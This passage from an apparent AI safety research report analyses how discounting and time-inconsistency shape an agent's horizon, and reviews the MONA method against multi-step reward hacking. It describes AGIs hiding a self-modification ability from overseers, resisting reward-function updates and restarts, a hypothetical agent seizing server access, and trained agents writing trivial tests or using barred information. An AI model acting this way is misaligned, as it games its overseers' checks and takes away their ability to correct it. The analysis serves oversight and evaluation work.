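Developers can also train for this kind of foresight. Standard reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of a best plan is still the best plan when the agent gets there, but this is false for a time-inconsistent agent. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose an algorithm that works backwards from the final step, so that each decision takes account of what later selves will do. When the environment is unpredictable, they prefer these plans to binding plans made at the start, which may no longer fit later events. Their method covers tasks with a known end, and they apply it to choosing an investment portfolio. It shows that developers can build in sophistication deliberately, but not whether a general-purpose system would acquire it on its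 own.

### What could bind a later self

A commitment device for the main plan has to bind a later self that would accept a loss of up to 0.505 to escape it, which rules out many such devices.

With little effort, the agent might write a note in a memory file telling its next self to carry out the plan. If the next self weighs rewards in the same way, it reads the note, values the plan at −0.505 and ignores it. The note works only if the next self follows instructions for some other reason. This is a real possibility, because developers train language models to follow written instructions, but the next self would then not be deciding by its discount function.

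Delegation has a similar weakness. The agent could hand the plan to another AI system or start a program that carries it out. But if the plan still requires the agent to give up 1 at the next step, its later self will want to stop the program, and will do so unless stopping it is impossible or means giving up at least 0.505.

People face the same difficulty with money. Laibson models a consumer who can hold an asset that takes one period to sell. The delay stops the consumer from spending the money today, but the commitment is imperfect because the consumer can start the sale now and spend the proceeds next period. He suggests that financial innovation may have lowered American savings by making such assets easier to sell, which left people without that way to commit themselves.

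Overseers could use the same effect on purpose. If they made every change to an agent's permissions, processes and settings easy to reverse one step later, the quasi-hyperbolic agent would cancel the main plan itself. A sophisticated agent would foresee the cancellation and not start the plan. This only helps with plans in the third row of the table, since in the second row the later self wants the plan to go ahead. It also does nothing against a consistently patient agent.

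### Miller and Yampolskiy on self-modification

The agent's most thorough commitment device would be to change its own time preferences. James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might have good reason to do this.

They start from economists' definition of rationality, in which an agent can compare any two options, ranks them without going in circles, and picks the one it prefers. This definition doesn't require today's ranking to match tomorrow's. They think an agent's present and future selves can disagree without either being irrational, just as two people can. They also expect that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That inference is weaker than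 it sounds, since the number of inconsistent discount functions doesn't show which ones training tends to produce.

An agent's current preferences cover how its later selves should trade off one date against another. If the agent expects them to choose differently, it regards that as a loss, much as it would regard interference by another agent. AI researchers usually expect an agent to protect its goals from change, because an agent with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI dealing with other agents might change its own goals to make its promises believable or to resist blackmail, provided that those agents could at least partly observe the change. A time-inconsistent agent has a similar reason to change its goals even when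 it is alone, because its later selves take the place of the other agents.

Miller and Yampolskiy describe the change for an agent with weights 1/(1 + t). The agent would rewrite its future weights as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the modification, so that each date keeps the weight the original self gave it. In their example, an agent on Monday prefers 30 on Wednesday (worth 10) to 16 on Tuesday (worth 8), but on Tuesday it would take the 16, because 30 a day later is worth only 15. If it modifies itself on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits (own calculation for the modified agent).

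The modified agent also grows more patient over time. When modified, it gives the next step half the weight of the present one, and after 98 steps it gives the next step 0.99 of the weight. The quasi-hyperbolic agent from the main example would change faster. It wants its next self to judge plans with gamma = 0.99, so its W would jump from 9.9 to 99 in a single step (own calculations).

A simulation by Lamont and colleagues shows roughly what the slower change would look like. They tested *power discounting*, in which weights depend on the agent's age in almost exactly this way. For about the first hundred steps, the agent took only the small reward. It then began to alternate, and by the end it was going only for the large one. It never departed from its plans. Someone who had watched only the first hundred steps would have called it short-sighted, and knowing that it was time-consistent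 would not have corrected that impression.

Several things might stop an AGI from modifying itself. Its developers may have prevented it from doing so, it may dislike being modified, or it may find another way to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it might do this by reducing its later self's intelligence, resources or information, so that the later self does better by trusting the old plan. This works only if the earlier self can anticipate most of the situations its later self will meet. Miller and Yampolskiy also consider an AGI that is in too much of a hurry to capture resources to stop and modify itself, and one that can't define elapsed time well enough to do so because, under relativity, clocks run at different speeds.

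Their other reason, which matters more for oversight, is that an AGI might put off the change while it is still under human control, to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. A reviewer therefore can't treat the absence of self-modification as evidence that a system has no preference for it. Hiding the ability has a disadvantage for the quasi-hyperbolic agent, though, because until it changes itself it keeps abandoning plans it approved in advance.

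### Whether a short-sighted agent would stay that way

Participants in forum debates about short-sighted AI have argued the opposite. They say discounting is part of what the agent wants, so the agent has no reason to see it as a restraint. Becoming patient would bring results later, which the agent cares little about, and might worsen its results now. An agent that cares only about the present would therefore never make itself patient.

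The argument is sound for exponential agents with a positive gamma. The exponential agent in the main example values the plan at −0.098. If a change to its settings would make its next self patient enough to carry out the plan, the agent would give up as much as 0.098 in value now to prevent that change. The agent therefore protects its short horizon, at least against changes it foresees and can stop. The argument fails for the quasi-hyperbolic agent, for the reasons Miller and Yampolskiy give.

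The safety argument relies most on the case where gamma = 0, but only half of it holds there. An agent with gamma = 0 neither gains nor loses by making its later selves patient, because their horizon affects only later rewards, and it gives those no weight. It will therefore refuse any change that reduces its immediate reward and accept any change that increases it, regardless of what the change does to its horizon. If the coding agent gets 0.01 more reward for a patch that also happens to rewrite its own training settings, it writes that patch. The next self may then have gamma = 0.99, and if so, it will try to keep its new horizon.

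So an agent with gamma = 0 doesn't resist correction, which is useful to developers, but it also won't resist an accident, an attacker or a careless retraining run that lengthens its horizon. A safety argument that relies on gamma = 0 needs something outside the agent to hold the value fixed, such as restricted access to its weights and settings. (It also needs to rule out cooperation between the agent's separate time steps, which a later section discusses.)

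### When inconsistency makes an agent safer

If an agent's long-term plan is to gain power, it may be less dangerous if it keeps abandoning the plan than if it carries it out. When the step arrives, a consistently patient agent with gamma = 0.99 values the main plan at +3.95 and goes ahead (own calculation). The quasi-hyperbolic agent also favors the plan in advance but does nothing when the step arrives.

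This protection is easy to lose. It works for naive agents, and for sophisticated ones that have no strong commitment device and face a plan in the third row of the cost table. The plan must also demand its whole sacrifice at once. Suppose the agent can instead split a sacrifice of 1 into ten steps of 0.1, with the gains starting after the last step. At the first step, the quasi-hyperbolic agent values the whole plan at about +0.27, and it values the remaining plan more at each later step. A naive agent may still put off starting, but a sophisticated one would rather start than never do so (own calculation). Later selves also have no reason to reject a plan in which every stage brings an immediate net benefit, as when extra computing power also improves the current patch.

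The timing of the reward also matters. In a second version of the four-film example, O'Donoghue and Rabin give the person a coupon for one film, usable in any week, so acting brings an immediate reward. Someone with time-consistent preferences waits for the film worth 13. A naive person gives in at week 3 and sees the film worth 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in at week 3, so would not wait at week 2 either, and, foreseeing that too, uses the coupon in week 1 for the film worth 3.

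Some worries about AI have this second structure. A system that intends to turn against its operators may do better by waiting until it is stronger. If it is strongly biased towards the present and the payoff comes as soon as it acts, it may act early and gain little, and operators would have a better chance of catching it while it is weak. This is only an analogy from a small model, and an early attempt could still do serious harm.

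Whether an agent foresees its own changes can matter even when the inconsistency has nothing to do with discounting. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that judge the future by their current reward function. If people update that function, the agent's later selves will pursue something different. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to resist the update and may try to preserve its current reward function, while a naive agent, which ignores the possibility, lacks that reason. A designer might therefore prefer the naive agent, but would have to keep it naive as it got better at predicting its own behaviour.

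Inconsistency also hinders useful work. The agent that puts off seizing server access forever will also put off forever a long refactoring job that reduces its reward at the start. Developers who notice this have a reason to fix it with commitment devices, such as reminders, enforced schedules or plans the agent can't revise. The agent could also use these devices to carry out harmful plans.

Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can, and Lattimore and Hutter also recommend avoiding inconsistency. Both are right that consistent agents are easier to predict, but for safety the advice also needs a limit on W. The agents with gamma = 0.099 and gamma = 0.99 are equally consistent, yet only the one with gamma = 0.099 rejects the plan.

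## Looking for ways the discounting could be mixed or change

The second premise of the safety argument, that the total future weight W stays the same, can fail without anyone choosing a longer horizon. Developers may add a small long-run term to a short-sighted objective. The system may get better at predicting the future, or its discount weights may depend on how long it has been running. A test that covers only the next step or two, or only the start of a run, can miss all of these changes.

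### A small share of a long-run goal

Suppose the coding agent's developers want it to care mostly about the current patch and slightly about how the software fares over the years. They give a share 1 − ε (epsilon) of the objective to the present reward and the remaining share, ε, to an ordinary long-run return:

(1 − ε)·r₀ + ε·(r₀ + δ·r₁ + δ²·r₂ + …)

The present reward appears in both parts, so its weight is (1 − ε) + ε = 1. A reward n steps later appears only in the second part, with weight εδⁿ. The weights are therefore 1, εδ, εδ² and so on, which is exactly quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = ε (own derivation). The total future weight is

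W = ε·δ/(1 − δ)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.999, W is 9.99. An exponential agent that gives the next step the same weight, about 0.01, has a W of only about 0.01. The mixed agent would give up almost a thousand times as much now for a lasting gain, and it takes the server access, which needs a W above 6. Its developers could still truthfully say that 99% of its objective concerns the present step. A reviewer therefore needs a limit on ε·δ/(1 − δ), because a limit on ε alone means little when δ is close to 1 (own calculations):

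| δ | W when ε = 0.01 | Largest ε that keeps W at or below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.061 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.0060 |
| 0.9999 | 99.99 | 0.00060 |

This result assumes that the agent optimises the sum again at each step, treating the current step as the present. If it instead sets the weights once, at the first step, and keeps them, every later reward belongs to the long-run part. From the second step onwards, the agent is then an exponential discounter with δ = 0.999 and W = 999. Optimising again at each step keeps W at about 10, but it makes the agent time-inconsistent, with the behaviour described in the previous section.

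The training code can show which version the developers reinforce. If they score each action by the sum that starts at that action's own step, they are training the agent to start afresh each time. Measuring the long-run return from what the agent went on to do favours sophisticated behaviour, because the return then reflects how its later selves actually act, while predicting the return on the assumption that later selves will stick to the current plan favours naive behaviour (own reasoning).

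The long-run part won't always be a separate line in the code. The person who scores the patches might give slightly higher marks to kinds of patch that have worked out well in the past, for example. (The next section covers experiments in which outcomes enter the reward.)

### Objectives with many horizons

If an objective has more than two parts, W is the sum of each part's share multiplied by its own γ/(1 − γ), so a small but very patient part can easily dominate. With enough parts, the combined weights become hyperbolic. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to build a hyperbolic agent from exponential parts. Mixing all discount factors between 0 and 1 in equal proportions gives a weight of 1/(1 + n) at delay n, which is the hyperbola with k = 1. Other proportions give other values of k.

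For k = 9, most of the mix is extremely short-sighted. Half has a gamma below 0.002, and only about 0.1% has a gamma above 0.99. Yet that 0.1% supplies 63% of the weight at a delay of 100 (own calculations).

In practice, Fedus and colleagues' agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each of a limited set of discount factors, then adds the estimates. They tested it in a simple environment where the agent picks one of several paths. Longer paths lead to larger rewards but expose the agent to a risk of dying for longer. The simulation draws a new risk level for each episode and hides it from the agent. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for estimates using the best single discount factor.

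The results on Atari video games were less favourable to hyperbolic discounting itself. The agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned all the horizons and acted on only a single exponential horizon did about equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning to predict over many horizons. This gives developers a reason to put long-range value estimates inside a system that acts on a short horizon. Such estimates don't break the safety argument as long as they don't influence the agent's choices, but a reviewer should check that they don't.

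In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object that the hyperbolic agent's objective resets at every step, so its behaviour need not be optimal for any single fixed objective. Their agent keeps the weights it had at the start of the episode. As the episode goes on, the impatient parts of the mix shrink faster than the patient ones, so the effective discount factor approaches the largest gamma in the mix.

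This can happen quickly. If 99% of a mix has a gamma of 0.5 and 1% has a gamma of 0.999, W starts at about 11. Ten steps later, the patient part makes up 91% of the mix and W is about 910 (own calculation).

Developers may have a performance reason to make this change. Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 Atari games, and their version scored higher in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. It still did considerably better than a resetting agent that was given the elapsed time. They ran only three trials per game and trained for a fifth of the usual time, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

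Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no fixed weighting of objectives with different discount factors can meet three conditions together: the combined agent follows the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty, is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and is time-consistent. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a related result in 2015 for groups choosing a shared stream of consumption. If the members differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent unless it follows one member's preferences alone.

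Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives together gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

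The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, and the agent starts working. But the ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step, so after ten steps it is about 357 times its starting value (own calculation). As in Moghimi and colleagues' method, the most patient part comes to dominate. Pitis also suggests letting the influence of old weights fade, which limits the drift but introduces a little inconsistency.

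An agent with mixed horizons either keeps resetting its weights, which makes it time-inconsistent, or carries them forward and becomes more patient. This could affect any system that serves several people, such as Pitis's example of a household robot working for a couple who differ in patience. A reviewer should ask for every term in the objective, with its share and discount factor, and ask whether the system carries the weights from one step to the next.

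A system can also learn the mix itself. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) trained small agents on three grid-world tasks in turn, with 4,000 episodes on each. Each agent learned value estimates for several discount factors between 0.5 and 1, while a small network learned how much weight to give each estimate in each situation. On a task with many nearby rewards, the network gave most of the weight to discount factors between 0.5 and 0.97. On the next task, where the goal was distant, eight of the ten runs moved to a range of 0.875 to 0.998. The adjustment was less reliable on the third task, where only four runs settled on a discount factor that suited it.

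Nobody changed the agent's horizon between tasks. The network's own training target had no discounting, so the network tended to favour whichever horizon earned the most reward over the whole episode. A reviewer who finds a learned horizon like this should look at the target used to train it, because the starting value of gamma is a poor guide to its final value.

Testing only the two ends of the range isn't enough either. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The agent takes the second branch only if gamma is between about 0.28 and 0.72 (own calculation of the limits). A very short-sighted agent gives the 50 too little weight to choose that branch, and a very patient one gives the later loss almost as much weight as the gain. An agent whose gamma drifted from 0.1 to 0.9 would look safe in tests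 at those two values but make the bad choice in between.

### Not knowing how long it will run

An agent that cares equally about all dates can still act like a hyperbolic discounter if it doesn't expect to survive to the later ones. This can happen when the agent faces a constant risk of unknown size, a result that Fedus and colleagues credit to Sozou (1998). According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, the agent should average over the possible risks, which again produces a mixture of exponentials. When the agent's beliefs about the risk produce an exact hyperbola, k is the average risk rate.

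Such an agent becomes more patient as it survives. Suppose the coding agent thinks its developers might replace it at any step, and its beliefs correspond to k = 1. Each step that passes without a replacement is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent's weight on the next step rises exactly as it does for Miller and Yampolskiy's self-modifying agent (own calculation). The coding agent becomes more patient only by learning from experience, without modifying itself.

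A reviewer could vary what the system is told about how long it will run and check whether its choices change. If they do, a long and uneventful deployment, or a promise not to replace the system, could lengthen its horizon. An agent with a discount factor of zero (gamma = 0) would not respond to either.

### Better forecasts that look like growing patience

A system may also appear short-sighted because it can't predict very far ahead. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) study an agent with no time preference. The agent estimates the value of a future reward by simulating it. The simulations are right on average, but they get noisier as the reward gets further away. The agent therefore moves each estimate towards the value that such rewards usually have, and moves noisier estimates further.

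If the usual value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, then on average the agent acts as if it had multiplied the reward by

1/(1 + α·t)

Here α (alpha) is the variance of the noise at a delay of one step, divided by the variance of the rewards. Gabaix and Laibson call this *as-if discounting*. It has the same form as hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k.

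Now suppose the agent's forecasts improve and α falls from 0.1 to 0.001. At t = 100, the weight rises from 1/11 ≈ 0.09 to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. If the agent could give up 0.3 now for a reward of 1 at step 100, it would usually refuse before the improvement and accept after it (own calculations). Its objective hasn't changed, so inspecting its reward function wouldn't reveal this change in behavior.

The improvement might not require a new model. Gabaix and Laibson point out that averaging n simulations divides the variance of the noise by n, so running 100 simulations instead of one would lower α from 0.1 to 0.001. An AI system might get part of this benefit from more time to reason, but probably not all of it, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a mistaken belief about the world would distort every simulation in the same way.

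The evidence for this theory comes from people and animals, not trained AI systems. Gabaix and Laibson predict less as-if discounting in agents that are more intelligent, know the domain better or have longer to think. They cite an experiment in which people chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to decide how to divide a task between now and later. In another experiment, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a computer, but showed very little discounting when the same kind of choice looked like foraging. Some of these findings have other possible explanations. Still, the monkey experiment gives evaluators reason to worry that a system could seem short-sighted in an unfamiliar test environment but be much more patient in the work it knows best.

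Choices made under fixed conditions can't show whether an agent really discounts. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an observer who assumed ordinary discounting and fitted a curve to the choices of the agent in their model would recover its as-if discount function, even though the agent doesn't discount. Like a hyperbolic discounter, the agent also reverses its preferences as rewards get closer, but it does so because its information improves. It won't give up anything for a commitment device, and neither will a naive hyperbolic agent.

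A more informative test would be to give the system the same choices again, with reliable forecasts or more time to think. If the system becomes more patient, poor foresight explained at least part of its earlier behaviour. Evaluators would have to repeat the test for each more capable version.

Real discounting is much better protection than poor foresight. If an agent has both, its weight at delay n is about γⁿ/(1 + αn), so W can't exceed γ/(1 − γ) however good its forecasts become, and with γ = 0 better forecasts change nothing (own reasoning). With as-if discounting alone, every weight moves towards 1 as forecasts improve and α falls. Better foresight can make bad behaviour more attractive, but it also makes the agent give more weight to late punishments, so an agent that expects people to discover a deception eventually may become less willing to try it.

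### Horizons that depend on age

The remaining way for a horizon to change is through the agent's own rule for weighting dates. Lattimore and Hutter's proportionality test, mentioned earlier, shows whether such a rule is time-consistent. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a single number a(k) such that

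d(k, t) = a(k)·d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the agent's ranking of plans unchanged, so this condition is enough. It is also necessary, because if the relative weight of two dates changes between step 1 and step k, the agent will reverse its ranking of some pair of rewards on those dates.

The table applies the test to the forms of short horizon from the earlier section, plus one new form. It shows the weights the agent gives steps 3 to 6, first at step 1 and then at step 3 (own calculations).

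| Form | Seen from step 1 | Seen from step 3 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline after step 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| Rolling window of 3 steps | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | no |
| Gamma = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | fails, but without conflict |
| Gamma = 0.1 | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | yes |
| Power discounting, 1/t² | 0.111, 0.063, 0.040, 0.028 | 1, 0.563, 0.360, 0.250 | yes |

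The fixed deadline passes only if the date never moves. Suppose an operator gives the coding agent a deadline twenty steps away and renews it every ten steps. Each renewal changes the weight of the steps between the old deadline and the new one from 0 to 1, which no single multiplier can do. W also falls only from 19 to 10 before jumping back to 19, so it stays above 6, the level at which the agent takes the server access (own calculation). A reviewer should therefore check whether anyone has extended the deadline before and who can extend it.

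The rolling window fails the test, but the inconsistency doesn't stop the agent from carrying out harmful plans. A quasi-hyperbolic agent may put off a plan that involves a loss because it gives later losses less weight. An agent with a rolling window gives full weight to a loss anywhere in the window, so waiting doesn't reduce the loss and forfeits a step of gains. If the window is long enough for the coding agent to want the server access, the agent takes it immediately (own calculation).

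Gamma = 0 is formally a rolling window of one step, the only window length that doesn't lead to reversals.

*Power discounting*, the last row, shows why consistency alone doesn't make an agent safe. A reward's weight falls as a power of its date, counted from when the agent started. Moving from step 1 to step 3 multiplies every weight in the table by 9, so the agent passes the test. But as the agent gets older, it discounts each further step of delay less. With weights of 1/t², W is about 0.64 at step 1, 9.5 at step 10 and 99.5 at step 100 (own calculation).

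In the coding example, this agent loses 0.3 by taking server access and makes a lasting gain of 0.05 per step. At step 1, it would rather never have access than take it immediately, but its best plan is to write good patches for twelve steps and take access at the thirteenth. It still agrees with this plan at each of those twelve steps and carries it out at the thirteenth (own calculation). A reviewer who tested only for preference reversals would find none.

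Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between a small immediate reward and a much larger one six steps away. They tested exponential discounting as well as the hyperbolic and power forms described in the previous section. The exponential agent always took the small reward when gamma was 0.4 or below and always went for the large one when gamma was 0.6 or above. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which they attributed to errors in their approximate planning method. The power agent earned 15,412 in total, a little under half of what a consistently far-sighted agent would have earned.

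The theory predicts the power agent's switch from short-sighted to far-sighted behaviour, but not its timing. Lamont and colleagues used weights inversely proportional to the date raised to the power 1.01. With those weights, the agent at the first step values the large reward at about 164 and six small ones at about 10 (own calculation), so it should have pursued the large reward from the start. Its short-sighted behaviour over the first hundred steps probably came from the planning method or the code. Lamont and colleagues had already found this agent harder to plan for than the others, and had given it ten times as many simulated futures per decision. The run is therefore poor evidence about how quickly such an agent would change.

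Their inconsistency check also compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier, so it could miss slow changes. Small changes can matter if there are enough of them. Lattimore and Hutter's limit on the loss from inconsistency adds up the changes in the agent's discount weights from each step to the next, and they construct a case where the loss nearly reaches that limit. A reviewer should compare the agent's current discount weights with the original ones as well as with those from the last audit.

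To find out whether weights depend on age, a reviewer can check whether the code discounts a reward by its delay or by its date, and whether anything adjusts gamma over time. Fedus and colleagues cite work that deliberately varies gamma during training to make learning more stable. If an agent's horizon grows with age, developers could keep W low by restarting the agent regularly, as long as each restart also clears whatever it uses to count steps. But the agent would have some reason to prevent a restart, because afterwards it would weigh the remaining dates differently than it does now.

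## Checking what the training reward can see: the MONA method

Developers can control how much of the future an agent's training signal covers, though they can't directly set the trained agent's discount weights. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Google DeepMind researchers published in January 2025, limits the signal to a single step but is still meant to train agents for long tasks.

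*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for preventing *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough to earn a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The coding agent's server access is an example, because the agent writes a worse patch now to get better scores later.

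Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad. MONA is meant to work even then, because the overseer only has to see no particular reason to reward the first move of a hack, even if they don't recognise it as dangerous.

### Three training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the action at step i according to the sum

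r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … up to the end of the episode

The one-step objective keeps only r(i), which is the same as setting gamma to 0. This is too little for most long tasks, because the early steps often earn nothing by themselves. MONA therefore adds an approval term A(i), the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects:

r(i) + A(i)

An agent trained this way can still learn to do things that only help much later, provided that the overseer expected them to help.

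Taking server access lowers the coding agent's reward by 0.3 now and raises it by a total of 0.95 over the remaining 19 patches. Ordinary training without discounting scores the move at +0.65 relative to writing a normal patch, while the one-step objective scores it at −0.3. MONA scores it at −0.3 plus any extra approval from the overseer, so training favours server access only if that extra approval exceeds 0.3 (own calculation). The later gain of 0.95 affects MONA's score only if the overseer foresees it. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, told Filan that the first steps of a multi-step hack tend to look odd for the task, and that an overseer who finds them odd will score them lower than a normal action, even without any further objection.

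The overseer can produce the approval in many ways, such as applying a hand-written rule, using a model of human preferences or carrying out a whole research project. The agent may explain why its action is good, although that makes single-step hacking more likely. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. This excludes several published methods that generate step-by-step feedback automatically.

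Step-by-step feedback is also not enough to make training myopic. Under *process supervision*, developers score each step of the agent's work, but they often still credit earlier steps for later rewards. The agent then learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score. If a developer reports using "step-level rewards", a reviewer needs to check whether the training algorithm adds those rewards up over time.

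### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. According to their Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing its action at step i has an incentive to control the state s(i) that the action affects and the immediate reward and approval at that step, but not any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end.

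The proof uses a *causal influence diagram*, which draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects and marks the ones the agent is trying to maximise. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that the agent in such a diagram can have an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through X, to something it is maximising. Under ordinary training, the action affects s(i), which affects s(i+1), and so on to some later state s(j) and its reward r(j). Since r(j) counts towards the total, every variable in the chain meets this condition. Under MONA, the action is scored only on the immediate reward and the approval, and the only chains to these run through s(i). Later rewards don't count towards the action's score or affect anything that does.

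The half of the theorem that matters for safety, the absence of an incentive, requires a diagram with no arrow from later states into approval. If the overseer looks at later states before approving, this restores the missing chain and the theorem no longer applies. Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval at the current step, for instance by making a poor action look promising.

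The result applies to an agent that actually maximises the MONA score, so it does not cover the deceptively aligned coding agent from the first section.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards and approval, so in the main comparison they differed only in whether later rewards could be credited to earlier actions.

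In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second copy of the model rated from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the code, and its reward for this step was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. The test rating counted for a tenth as much as the code score. Under ordinary training, a drop in the rating from 1 to 0 would lower the agent's total reward by only 0.1, while writing easy tests could raise its reward at the second step by far more (own calculation). The researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds.

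After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was writing one trivial test and repeating it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests not used in training. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

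Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and would earn a full rating. Lindner answered that the model doing the rating probably had a slight preference for more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He would still expect good tests in that version, because the model already tends to write reasonable tests and training would give it no reason to stop. Filan wasn't convinced, since trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. If Filan is right, a MONA agent could drift into the first half of a hack because nothing in training discourages it. A small penalty for the opening move would prevent this, much as the basic safety argument requires c to be above zero.

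The second environment was a loan decision, again in two steps with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and with five seeds for each method. The agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The agent was not supposed to use nationality, and an automated monitor penalised references to it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

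The MONA agent scored close to that limit and the ordinarily trained agent scored above it. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinarily trained agent's decisions therefore depended on information it was barred from using. The monitor doesn't explain the difference, since the results were much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty.

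They also tested whether the ordinarily trained agent's strategy needed both steps, by having an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the agent's rewritten applications. Early in training, the untrained copy did almost as well as the agent, so the strategy depended mostly on the first step, the rewriting. By the end, about half of the agent's reward depended on the agent making the decision itself. Ordinary training had first found something close to a single-step hack, and only later one that coordinated both steps.

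The third environment is a toy four-by-four grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The second box earns as much as 100 steps lose, and an episode lasts only 50, so under ordinary training this hack increases the total reward whenever the agent has time for it (own calculation). The researchers' approval signal was the long-run value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended, so this signal already encoded the right answer. The MONA agent learned to push in one box, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera.

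*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, reports figures for a version of this experiment that trained a neural network. The ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from result files the original team released, so they confirm what the team found but do not come from an independent training run.

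The researchers designed all three environments to bring out multi-step hacking. In the coding task they even told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because otherwise it was already too good for training to improve it. They also describe a fourth environment that didn't produce such hacking. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several forms of cooperation but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training set-up. Even so, the result shows that ordinary training does not always settle on a multi-step hack, even when one is available and earns a higher reward. The absence of a hack under MONA is therefore informative only if ordinary training learns the hack on the same task.

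### When approval depends on what happens next

The most useful result for a reviewer is a failure in another version of the loan task. The researchers computed the approval for the first step by letting a frozen model finish the episode and scoring its decision. Although the training objective still covered a single step, the trained agent again made decisions that depended on nationality.

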